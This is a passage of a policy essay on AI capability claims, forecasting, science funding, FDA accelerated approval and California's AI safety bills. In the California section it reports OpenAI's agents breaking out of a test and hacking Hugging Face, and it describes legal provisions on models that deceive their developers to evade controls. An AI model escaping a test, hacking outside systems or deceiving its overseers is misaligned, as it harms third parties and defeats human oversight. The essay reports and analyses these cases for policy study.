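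The dispute is about how much credit Claude deserves, so another laboratory couldn't settle it by confirming that the enzymes do what Anthropic says. Someone would have to compare what the group already knew with what Claude added. Dated notebooks and a full record of the group's exchanges with Claude would help. Anthropic would have a strong case if they showed that Claude proposed a function nobody had considered, and an experiment then confirmed it. If the group had already suspected the answer, Claude might have saved it some months, a real but much smaller benefit.

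Even a computer-checked proof can leave open the question of who had the idea first. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his own progress with Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that both projects relied heavily on Lean, which can show that both groups' theorems are true. Buckmaster accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher denied. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI for rushing out its announcement without properly citing earlier work.

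### How well sceptics have forecast

Within a year of the Erdős episode, AI had solved hard open problems. People had underestimated its progress in mathematics before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked forecasters how likely an AI system was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI experts put the chance at 8.6% on average. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, put it at 2.3%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

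One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. But in 2026 the institute found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress. Policymakers who rely on the typical expert's three-year forecasts of AI capabilities should therefore probably expect somewhat more progress than those forecasts predict.

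It would be a mistake to raise every forecast about AI in the same way, because the institute's finding rests on benchmarks, whose answers can be marked. Forecasts about what AI will change in a workplace have often overestimated the change. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. A decade later, hospitals still need radiologists, and in the Swedish screening trial at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Hinton may have been nearly right about the software, but he was much too early in expecting hospitals to manage without radiologists.

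A few examples can't establish a rule, but the difference has a plausible explanation. When a computer can mark the answers, developers can train a model on millions of attempts and quickly find out which ones worked, which nobody can do with patients. It is better to be sceptical of particular claims until someone checks them, as Bloom was, without assuming that the next claim will fail too.

### From a theorem to a cure

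In December 2026, Sam Altman told a conference that AI was fuelling a "new renaissance" and that OpenAI's next models would help people to "discover new science", according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He pointed out that few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. He was right about that, so his forecasts deserve more weight, though how much more is an open question.

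For the investor who gave powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2028, and cures a 30% chance of following by 2036 if it did, the overall chance was 18%. The Riemann proof is good evidence about the first step, because an AI system did work that had defeated the best mathematicians for 167 years. If the proof persuades her to raise the 60% to 90%, her overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. That is a big change, but even certainty about powerful AI would take her only to 30%, because the proof gives little evidence about whether cures would follow.

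International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, so it won't do much for the public soon. Many theorems that depended on it are now certain, which is a great gain for mathematics. But engineers who wanted to use those theorems could already assume the hypothesis was true, as most mathematicians did, so the proof changes little about what they can build.

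Some verified results add even less to knowledge. Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, work that Buzzard had a five-year grant to do. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. The result does show that Claude can do work in days that a team of specialists expected to take years.

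A theorem about medicine would still be a long way from a cure. An AI system might prove that one schedule of doses shrinks a tumour faster than any other, given certain equations for tumour growth. Lean could confirm the proof in an afternoon. But the equations might assume that a cancer responds to the tenth dose as it did to the first, and real tumours often become resistant. Researchers would have to test whether the equations describe real patients, first in the laboratory and then in a randomised trial, with all the delays that drug developers warn about. If the schedule worked, regulators would still have to approve it, and hospitals would have to adopt it and afford the drug.

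In software, a proof can benefit people much sooner. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that programs work as intended. If an AI system proved that a hospital drug pump's program would never deliver more than the dose a nurse had set, patients would be safer as soon as the hospital installed that program, provided the pump's hardware worked. The proof would not protect a patient if the nurse had set the wrong dose.

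## Promised benefits as a reason to change the rules in Washington

Anyone with a powerful enough computer could check the Riemann proof without asking the government, but a new drug, power line or reactor needs official approval. Companies that promise such products often ask Washington to change the rules so they can deliver them sooner. Federal agencies make similar promises when they want money from Congress.

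### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how people talked about AI at six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses testified over 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Three themes came up often: AI could bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies serve the national interest by building it.

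Leach found that industry witnesses often described benefits that AI could not yet deliver. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI was building tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." Leach also found that senators often dropped such qualifications. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, spoke of "enormously productive uses" and listed curing cancer, screening X-rays and helping to stop climate change. Researchers could already test AI on X-rays in 2023, but curing cancer and helping to stop climate change were still hopes.

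Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the largest figure. He put the cash value of artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach points out that he didn't explain this at the hearing, but he had published the calculation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He supposed that such a system could give everyone on Earth a comfortable standard of living, which would raise the world's annual output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, an extra dollar every year forever is worth $20 today, so the gain in trillions of dollars is:

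(750 − 76) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 13,500

This figure assumes complete success, with the extra output starting immediately. If the extra output began 30 years from now, it would be worth about $3.1 quadrillion today. The calculation also leaves out the chance that nobody builds such a system, or that it does great harm.

Russell called the figure "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", but he wasn't using it to ask for lighter rules. That March, he had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Someone who expects vast benefits can still want strict regulation, partly because the prospect of those benefits tempts companies to take risks.

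Leach argues that these promises made AI's harms seem worth accepting and narrowed the choices that senators considered. The testimony partly supports this. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, so that Congress could reduce risks without "hindering innovation". But at the same hearing Altman proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan for licensing. Altman and Blumenthal had both spoken of curing cancer, yet they made some of the strictest proposals. Congress didn't adopt them, but most bills fail, and transcripts can't show whether the promises were a reason.

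The study is one person's reading of the hearings, and Leach is openly critical of the industry, as the word "misunderstandings" in her title suggests. She gives examples of each theme but doesn't count how often it came up, so readers can't tell how much of the 15 hours each theme filled. Her claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is also doubtful. She counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, but her own table lists 21 witnesses and places only eight simply in the industry. The table lists five more with a partial or past connection, including well-known critics such as Gary Marcus and Helen Toner. The quotations do show senators repeating large promises without caveats, though the senators may not have learned them from the companies.

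### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It describes AI as "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once" and recommends more than 90 federal actions, including faster environmental permits for data centres and the removal of rules that hold AI back. The plan names agencies to carry out its recommendations, but it sets no figure or deadline for the benefits themselves, such as a specific rate of economic growth by 2030. It also recommends that NIST, the federal standards agency, work with fields such as healthcare and farming to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. This would help supply the missing evidence, but no permit or exemption in the plan depends on what NIST finds.

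The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes a second programme, the Genesis Mission, as building on the plan. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 to give scientists at the national laboratories and elsewhere a shared platform of data, supercomputers and AI models. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

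The order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department must also report every year, starting by 24 November 2026, on matters such as "measurable scientific advances", publications and prototypes. Congress can use these deadlines to check whether the department has done the work, but they are less useful for judging whether the work was worth doing, because the order sets no target for the results.

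The Department of Energy (2025) set the target in its accompanying announcement, which promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". That would take growth of about 7.2% a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further. Scientific American reported his claim that AI would shorten discovery from years to days or even hours.

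The promised doubling is a specific target, but it isn't clear which research it covers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions only the productivity of federal research, which the mission is to "dramatically expand". In June 2026 Darío Gil, the mission's director, applied the doubling to the whole country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The federal government pays for only about a fifth of that research.

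The starting year matters too. The fact sheet cites a decline in new drug approvals since the 1990s as a sign that science has stalled. American regulators approved 53 new drugs in 1996, 18 in 2007 and 50 in 2024, so approvals fell slightly since 1996 but rose sharply since 2007. They more than doubled between 2007 and 2017, when they reached 46, with almost no help from AI. If officials don't choose a measure and a starting year in advance, they could easily find something that had doubled by 2035 and credit it to Genesis.

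In February 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced 26 challenges, each chosen for its potential to deliver "measurable benefits". Some of the targets are specific and measurable, as the trade publication Power Magazine described them, but others lack a number, a date or both. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* aims to deliver nuclear energy at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, but gives no date. For nuclear waste cleanup, a $540 billion liability, it gives a date of 2040 but promises only a "significant" reduction. The buildings challenge promises lower costs and shorter construction times, without a number or a date. Another target is to make grid connection decisions "up to" 100 times faster, which a 10% improvement would technically meet.

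IFP, a Washington think tank that supports the programme, makes much the same complaint in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. It notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the mission has 26 challenges. It wants the department to choose fewer and to set specific targets, such as how much it expects to cut electricity costs, and it wants Congress to require clear goals before adding money. The department has awarded $320 million for the platform and offered another $294 million for work on the challenges, and the president's 2027 budget requests $1.2 billion for a new office that would support the mission. Those sums are small compared with the cost of private data centres. The department also has a good record, since one of its laboratories started what became the Protein Data Bank, the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. That record is a reason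 to fund more shared scientific data, even for someone who doubts that the promised doubling will happen.

### The request to approve drugs faster

Amodei makes the most detailed request for new rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Axios covered on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with larger effects and fewer side effects. He writes that without reform, these candidates will "jam or overload" the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States, and its European counterpart.

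Amodei still supports some regulation. In the same essay, he asks the government to require independent testing of the most powerful AI models and to block the release of dangerous ones. He thinks AI itself brings new risks, whereas drug regulators designed their system for slower invention and for drug candidates that usually fail.

Most of his proposals would do little harm if his forecast is wrong. He wants regulators to write standards now for accepting AI methods, so they can adopt the methods as soon as they work. If AI never becomes good enough, regulators will have wasted only the effort of writing the standards. For instance, AI might predict a drug's toxicity well enough to replace tests on several animal species. A trial might also use a "synthetic control arm", which replaces some of the patients in the comparison group with existing data.

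He also asks for "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval", because he expects many treatments to "work really well out of the blue" and doesn't want regulators to be too sceptical of them. This relies much more on the forecast. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials now succeed. If AI raised that to 50%, an agency that approved every candidate without a trial would still be wrong half the time. The agency would have to identify the drugs that work really well before it could relax the rules only for them.

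In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his manifesto of 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that scientific progress might soon help to cure or prevent all diseases. He called for "streamlining how the FDA and other regulators test and approve new treatments", without saying which steps to change. The request appears in a passage about people using AI to make biological weapons. Zuckerberg would rather control dangerous materials and develop cures faster than limit what individuals can do with AI, so he is using the promise of faster cures to argue for looser limits on AI as well as quicker drug approval. But even Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, were authorised in the United States about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. A defence based on cures would need to be much faster than that, or people would need other protection while they waited.

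Amodei says a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. OpenAI's paper on drug development gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, and Schiller testified to the Senate that the average time from the first human trial to the application for approval is nine years. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about a year, and on a priority application within about eight months, so instant decisions would save at most about a year. If AI doubled the number of applications, the agency could prevent a queue by hiring more reviewers, without changing what companies have to prove.

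### Whether a better drug means a shorter trial

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo objects to Amodei's prediction in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. She argues that better drugs make a trial more likely to succeed but don't make it shorter.

Her best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Scientists can already predict fairly well which drugs will work, because a particular type of laboratory rat loses bone much as women do after menopause. About 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage trials. Trials are still expensive despite the good predictions, because fractures are rare and unpredictable. A trial usually has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

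However, Amodei's essay relies on drugs working better as well as being more likely to work, and a much more effective drug could be proven to work much sooner. Suppose 10,000 people join a trial, half of them get the drug, and 2% of those without it break a bone each year. By a standard statistical formula, researchers would need about 250 fractures to detect a 30% reduction in fractures, which would take about a year and a half. To detect a 60% reduction, they would need fewer than 40, which would take about three months.

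Three months of data wouldn't show whether the protection lasts. Researchers also need about 3,000 people on a drug to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000. And a strong effect saves little time if the disease develops slowly. If a drug prevented every case of Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds, a trial that waited for symptoms might still take decades, because hardly anyone in either group would fall ill sooner.

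Both Teslo and Amodei want regulators to accept more surrogate measures for slow diseases. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found regulators relied on short-term surrogates for about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research money. The two kinds of cancer may differ in other ways, but investors have an obvious reason to prefer diseases where results come sooner.

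AI could help find surrogates, but Teslo thinks institutions are the bigger obstacle. Qualifying bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years. She blames data scattered among companies, little funding for work that would benefit every company, and a slow, opaque procedure. She also recommends a system like Australia's, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only notify the regulator, which can still stop a trial. Industry leaders told her informally that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States. The FDA's 2027 budget request includes a similar pathway for some early studies, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026).

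Patients would benefit from these changes even if AI disappointed. OpenAI reports that the average length of clinical trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, so trials were getting slower well before AI companies promised a wave of drugs. A legislator can support the changes for that reason without relying on the forecast.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi suggest a general rule that each piece of evidence the FDA requires should answer a question that is still open. When a company copies an existing biological drug, laboratory tests can often show that the two are nearly identical, so another trial in patients may add little. But if a drug attacks Alzheimer's in a way nobody has tried in people, whether it works is still an open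 question, and it needs a trial however confident the AI's prediction is. Under this rule, the FDA could approve some AI-designed drugs faster without lowering its standards.

### How accelerated approval works

The FDA already has a way to act on early evidence. It introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying before trials could finish. The scheme covers drugs that treat serious conditions and offer an advantage over existing treatments. A company must show that its drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The FDA then lets the company sell the drug while it runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. The drug can get regular approval if that trial succeeds, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't complete it.

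Accelerated approval has sometimes worked very well. The leukaemia drug imatinib received it in 2001, and many people with a once deadly form of the disease now live about as long as anyone else. Some of them would have died if the drug had first had to be proven to extend survival.

The overall record for cancer drugs is weaker. A 2024 study in *JAMA* by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff included 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases (43%), but the FDA had still given regular approval in 29 (63%). Ten approvals (22%) had been withdrawn, and seven (15%) were unresolved.

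A drug without a proven benefit may still help. Some confirming trials measured how long a tumour stayed under control, and longer control could give patients more good months, though nobody has shown that it does. But the figures also mean that the FDA made at least nine provisional approvals permanent on the basis of another surrogate, without the evidence that was supposed to come later that patients lived longer or better.

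Withdrawal can also take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A trial with about 1,700 women found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the manufacturer fought to keep it on sale, and the FDA didn't withdraw it until 2023. Congress had strengthened the accelerated approval scheme a few months earlier, so the FDA can now require the confirming trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and can withdraw a failed drug more quickly.

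Amodei especially wants surrogates for diseases that destroy the brain, where their record so far is mixed. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its maker dropped the drug in 2024 without confirming that it helped patients. Lecanemab, which also clears amyloid, did help patients in its confirmatory trial, as amyloid clearance had predicted. But it slowed their decline by only 27% over 18 months, and amyloid clearance had not predicted that the benefit would be so modest.

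### Conditions for other promised benefits

Congress or an agency could attach similar conditions to other favours it grants because of promised benefits from AI. The following examples are hypothetical.

| What the government grants | Early evidence | Confirming test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to replace an animal test with an AI model | The model correctly identifies past drugs known to be poisonous | A random fifth of new drugs also go through the animal test | Companies must resume the animal test |
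| A grant to speed up reactor construction with AI | The AI tool finds faults in old reactor designs | Two projects with the tool finish design and licensing in half the usual time | The remaining payments stop |
| A tax break for a data centre that promises better local services | The company signs contracts with local hospitals and schools | Waiting times fall by more than in similar towns | The tax break ends and the company repays part of it |

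The first example is the closest to drug approval, because the FDA can compare the AI model with the test it replaces and can easily bring the old test back. Epstein and Niazi also want the agency to check such models against what happens to patients and to keep monitoring drugs after approval, which would catch harms that both the model and the animal tests missed.

This approach suits grants too. IFP points out that the Department of Energy can already use flexible contracts that pay companies as they reach milestones. A department could pay $20 million of a $100 million grant for a working prototype, another $30 million for a successful test and the last $50 million when the project meets its deadline. If the prototype worked but the test failed, the public would lose $20 million. The milestones would have to measure progress towards the benefit, because a company can publish papers and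 build prototypes without making a reactor cheaper.

A permit for a data centre is much harder to make provisional, because officials would hesitate to close a finished building even if the promised benefits never came. The government could still make the tax break or the discounted electricity provisional, and require the company to deposit money in advance to cover repayments. Some permissions, such as letting a company publish an AI model for anyone to download, can't be provisional at all, because the government can't recall the copies.

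Under the drug scheme, the FDA had to act to take Makena off the market, so delay favoured the manufacturer. A tax break or exemption could instead expire on a fixed date unless an independent evaluator confirmed the benefit. The company would then have a strong reason to start the confirming test early and finish it. But an honest company might lose a useful exemption because its test ran late, so the law should allow one short extension if the test is already under way.

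## California's AI safety bills and the demand for observed harm

American drug regulators can grant accelerated approval on early evidence because they can still withdraw a failed drug. The worst dangers that people attribute to AI, such as help with making a biological weapon, might cause irreversible harm. California's politicians have argued since 2024 about how much evidence a state needs before it acts on such dangers. The governor vetoed one bill, asked academics for a report, and then signed a narrower bill.

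### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which both houses passed in August 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a serious crime when done by a person.

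Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year.

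These duties would have applied even if no one had been hurt. The attorney general could have sought a fine for a violation that only created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million or $30 million. Developers would also have had to report within 72 hours any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", including theft of a model or a model acting in ways no user had requested.

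### Why Newsom vetoed it

Opponents called the harms speculative, but Wiener told KQED that they were "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid and building a chemical weapon. People are well known to attempt such things, but the bill also depended on the claim that large AI models would make the attempts more likely to succeed, and in 2024 the evidence for that was much weaker.

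Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and said the more than a dozen other AI bills he had just signed dealt with "specific, known risks".

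Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He thought the state should act in advance, but on the basis of a careful study of how AI's capabilities were developing. This is reasonable, but he didn't say how much study would be enough, so he could always ask for more.

Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest models. If small models can also be dangerous, the state has a reason to add rules for them, but not to leave the large ones unregulated. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

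### What the governor's experts counted as evidence

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a working group on the subject. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report argues that evidence-based policy should draw on observed harm and also on computer models, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. It points out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

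The nuclear example establishes the principle, but it is a very favourable case because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory of what happens inside the bomb. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do, and the working group itself calls the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. Reasoning about AI is still evidence, but it deserves less confidence than reasoning about bombs.

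Climate change is a better example of prediction under uncertainty. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to the working group, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. A government that waited to observe the damage would have let emissions build up for decades, and it couldn't have relied on the companies to share what they knew.

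The early internet shows why timing matters. Computer scientists were writing about weak security in the 1970s, when the network served a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, apparently only to count the connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The network kept much of its original design as it grew into a commercial system, and it was harder to add security later than it would have been to build it in from the start.

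In these cases the people who gave the warnings were right. The working group also discusses seat belts, building codes and pesticides, where regulation worked well. A fair sample would include warnings that turned out to be exaggerated. In 1974, for example, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments because of hazards nobody had observed. American officials issued strict guidelines in 1976, then gradually relaxed them as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. The precaution delayed some research, but it did little lasting damage because officials were willing to loosen the rules.

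The working group took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check what they publish, and that the law protect whistleblowers and set up a system for reporting incidents.

### What SB 53 enacted

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). SB 53 is much less demanding than SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of its text.

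| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
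| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of reasonable care | The developer chooses the content, then must publish and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody is harmed | Usually within 15 days, and mostly for incidents that cause harm |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

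Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, lists the provisions they dropped to answer opponents, including independent audits starting in 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. According to the committee, a July draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The final law doesn't require that disclosure.

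Some of SB 53's requirements apply before any harm has occurred. A large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a model can be dangerous before any customer has access to it.

The demand for observed harm remains mainly in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. One change the committee lists limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases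 catastrophic risk.

The definition mattered within months, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours, although its lawyers could have disputed whether the hack "demonstrably" raised the risk of a much larger harm. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

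OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could "bypass a third party's security controls". The proposal would cover behaviour that could lead to a breach, so the state would not have to wait for a death.

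### The evidence dilemma

Both bills involve a problem that the International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts, calls the *evidence dilemma*. The 2025 version warns that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that if policymakers wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

By November 2026 the wording had shifted slightly, putting more weight on how hard it is to get rid of a bad rule. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, "responding prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies", while delay could leave society vulnerable to serious risks. A legislature can reduce the risk of entrenchment by giving a rule an expiry date or requiring a review when better evidence arrives, but it has no similar way to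 reverse the effects of a catastrophe.

Ziosi and her co-authors see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it produces evidence that later laws can use. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But Ziosi and her co-authors say California needs better ways to test companies' claims and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

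### Two views of evidence-based policy

In 2025, Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and a large group of co-authors made a more general case for evidence in *Science*. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* argues that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. For example, governments could encourage companies to test models before release, and could protect independent researchers who look for flaws.

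Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. He counts theory and simulation among these methods, so his definition doesn't require observed harm. He also wants experts to build a scientific consensus as rigorous evidence accumulates, and takes the UN's climate panel as his model. That panel has produced six main reports in 37 years, but AI develops much faster. The California working group found that evidence of some severe risks had grown in the three months between its draft and final reports.

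Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can become a way to delay regulation. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful, but publicly called for more studies. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The paper adds that the available evidence is skewed even when everyone is honest, because companies choose what to disclose about their systems and researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before and are simple to measure. A regulator who weighs only the published evidence will therefore tend to neglect new kinds of harm.

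The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want governments to make companies disclose more, and both see producing evidence as a purpose of regulation. The California report, which Bommasani helped write, contains the same account of tobacco. The groups differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and his co-authors worry more about hasty rules based on hype, and Casper's group worries more that officials will do nothing while the evidence is missing.

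The tobacco comparison also has limits. By the mid-1950s researchers had strong statistical evidence that smokers died earlier, so the companies were denying a harm that others had already observed. Someone who asks for better evidence of an AI catastrophe isn't necessarily doing the same. It helps to check whether they support ways of getting that evidence. A company that asks for proof of danger looks much more like the tobacco industry if it opposes independent testing and incident reports than if it opens its models to outsiders.

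### The case against acting on speculative risks

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) against basing policy on forecasts of catastrophe. In their view, a credible probability needs a sound basis. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no tested theory to predict it, so any figure is a personal judgement that looks more precise than it is.

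Forecasts of this risk vary widely. In the 2022 tournament where forecasters underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that precautions can do harm. They argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and could leave society more fragile. They prefer *resilience*, meaning measures that limit the damage from many kinds of attack or accident, such as fixing software flaws faster. These measures are worth having even if the forecasts of catastrophe are wrong.

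Their argument is a good objection to a costly restriction justified by a single made-up probability. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because a government that does nothing is also judging that the risk is too small to be worth the cost of reducing. Officials can sometimes avoid guessing the probability by calculating how much a rule would have to reduce it to justify the rule's cost. Suppose a safety rule costs companies $50 million a year. To be worth that cost, it would have to cut the annual chance of a $1 billion accident by 5 percentage points, which is a large reduction. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would have to cut the chance by only 0.005 points, or 1 in 20,000.

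People can also abuse this method by imagining a catastrophe bad enough to make the required probability as small as they like, just as Pascal's mugger does by raising his offer. It is most useful for cheap measures and for harms that people can describe in some detail. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty by monitoring how AI is used and how it fails, so their argument is compatible with much of SB 53. It conflicts more with SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because someone would have had to decide what was unreasonable without good estimates of the risk.

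### What four quiet years can show

In the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there has been no publicly known AI catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes. Four years is too short a period to show that the risk is low.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through four years without one is (1 − p)⁴. To find the highest risk that the record doesn't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5%:

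(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

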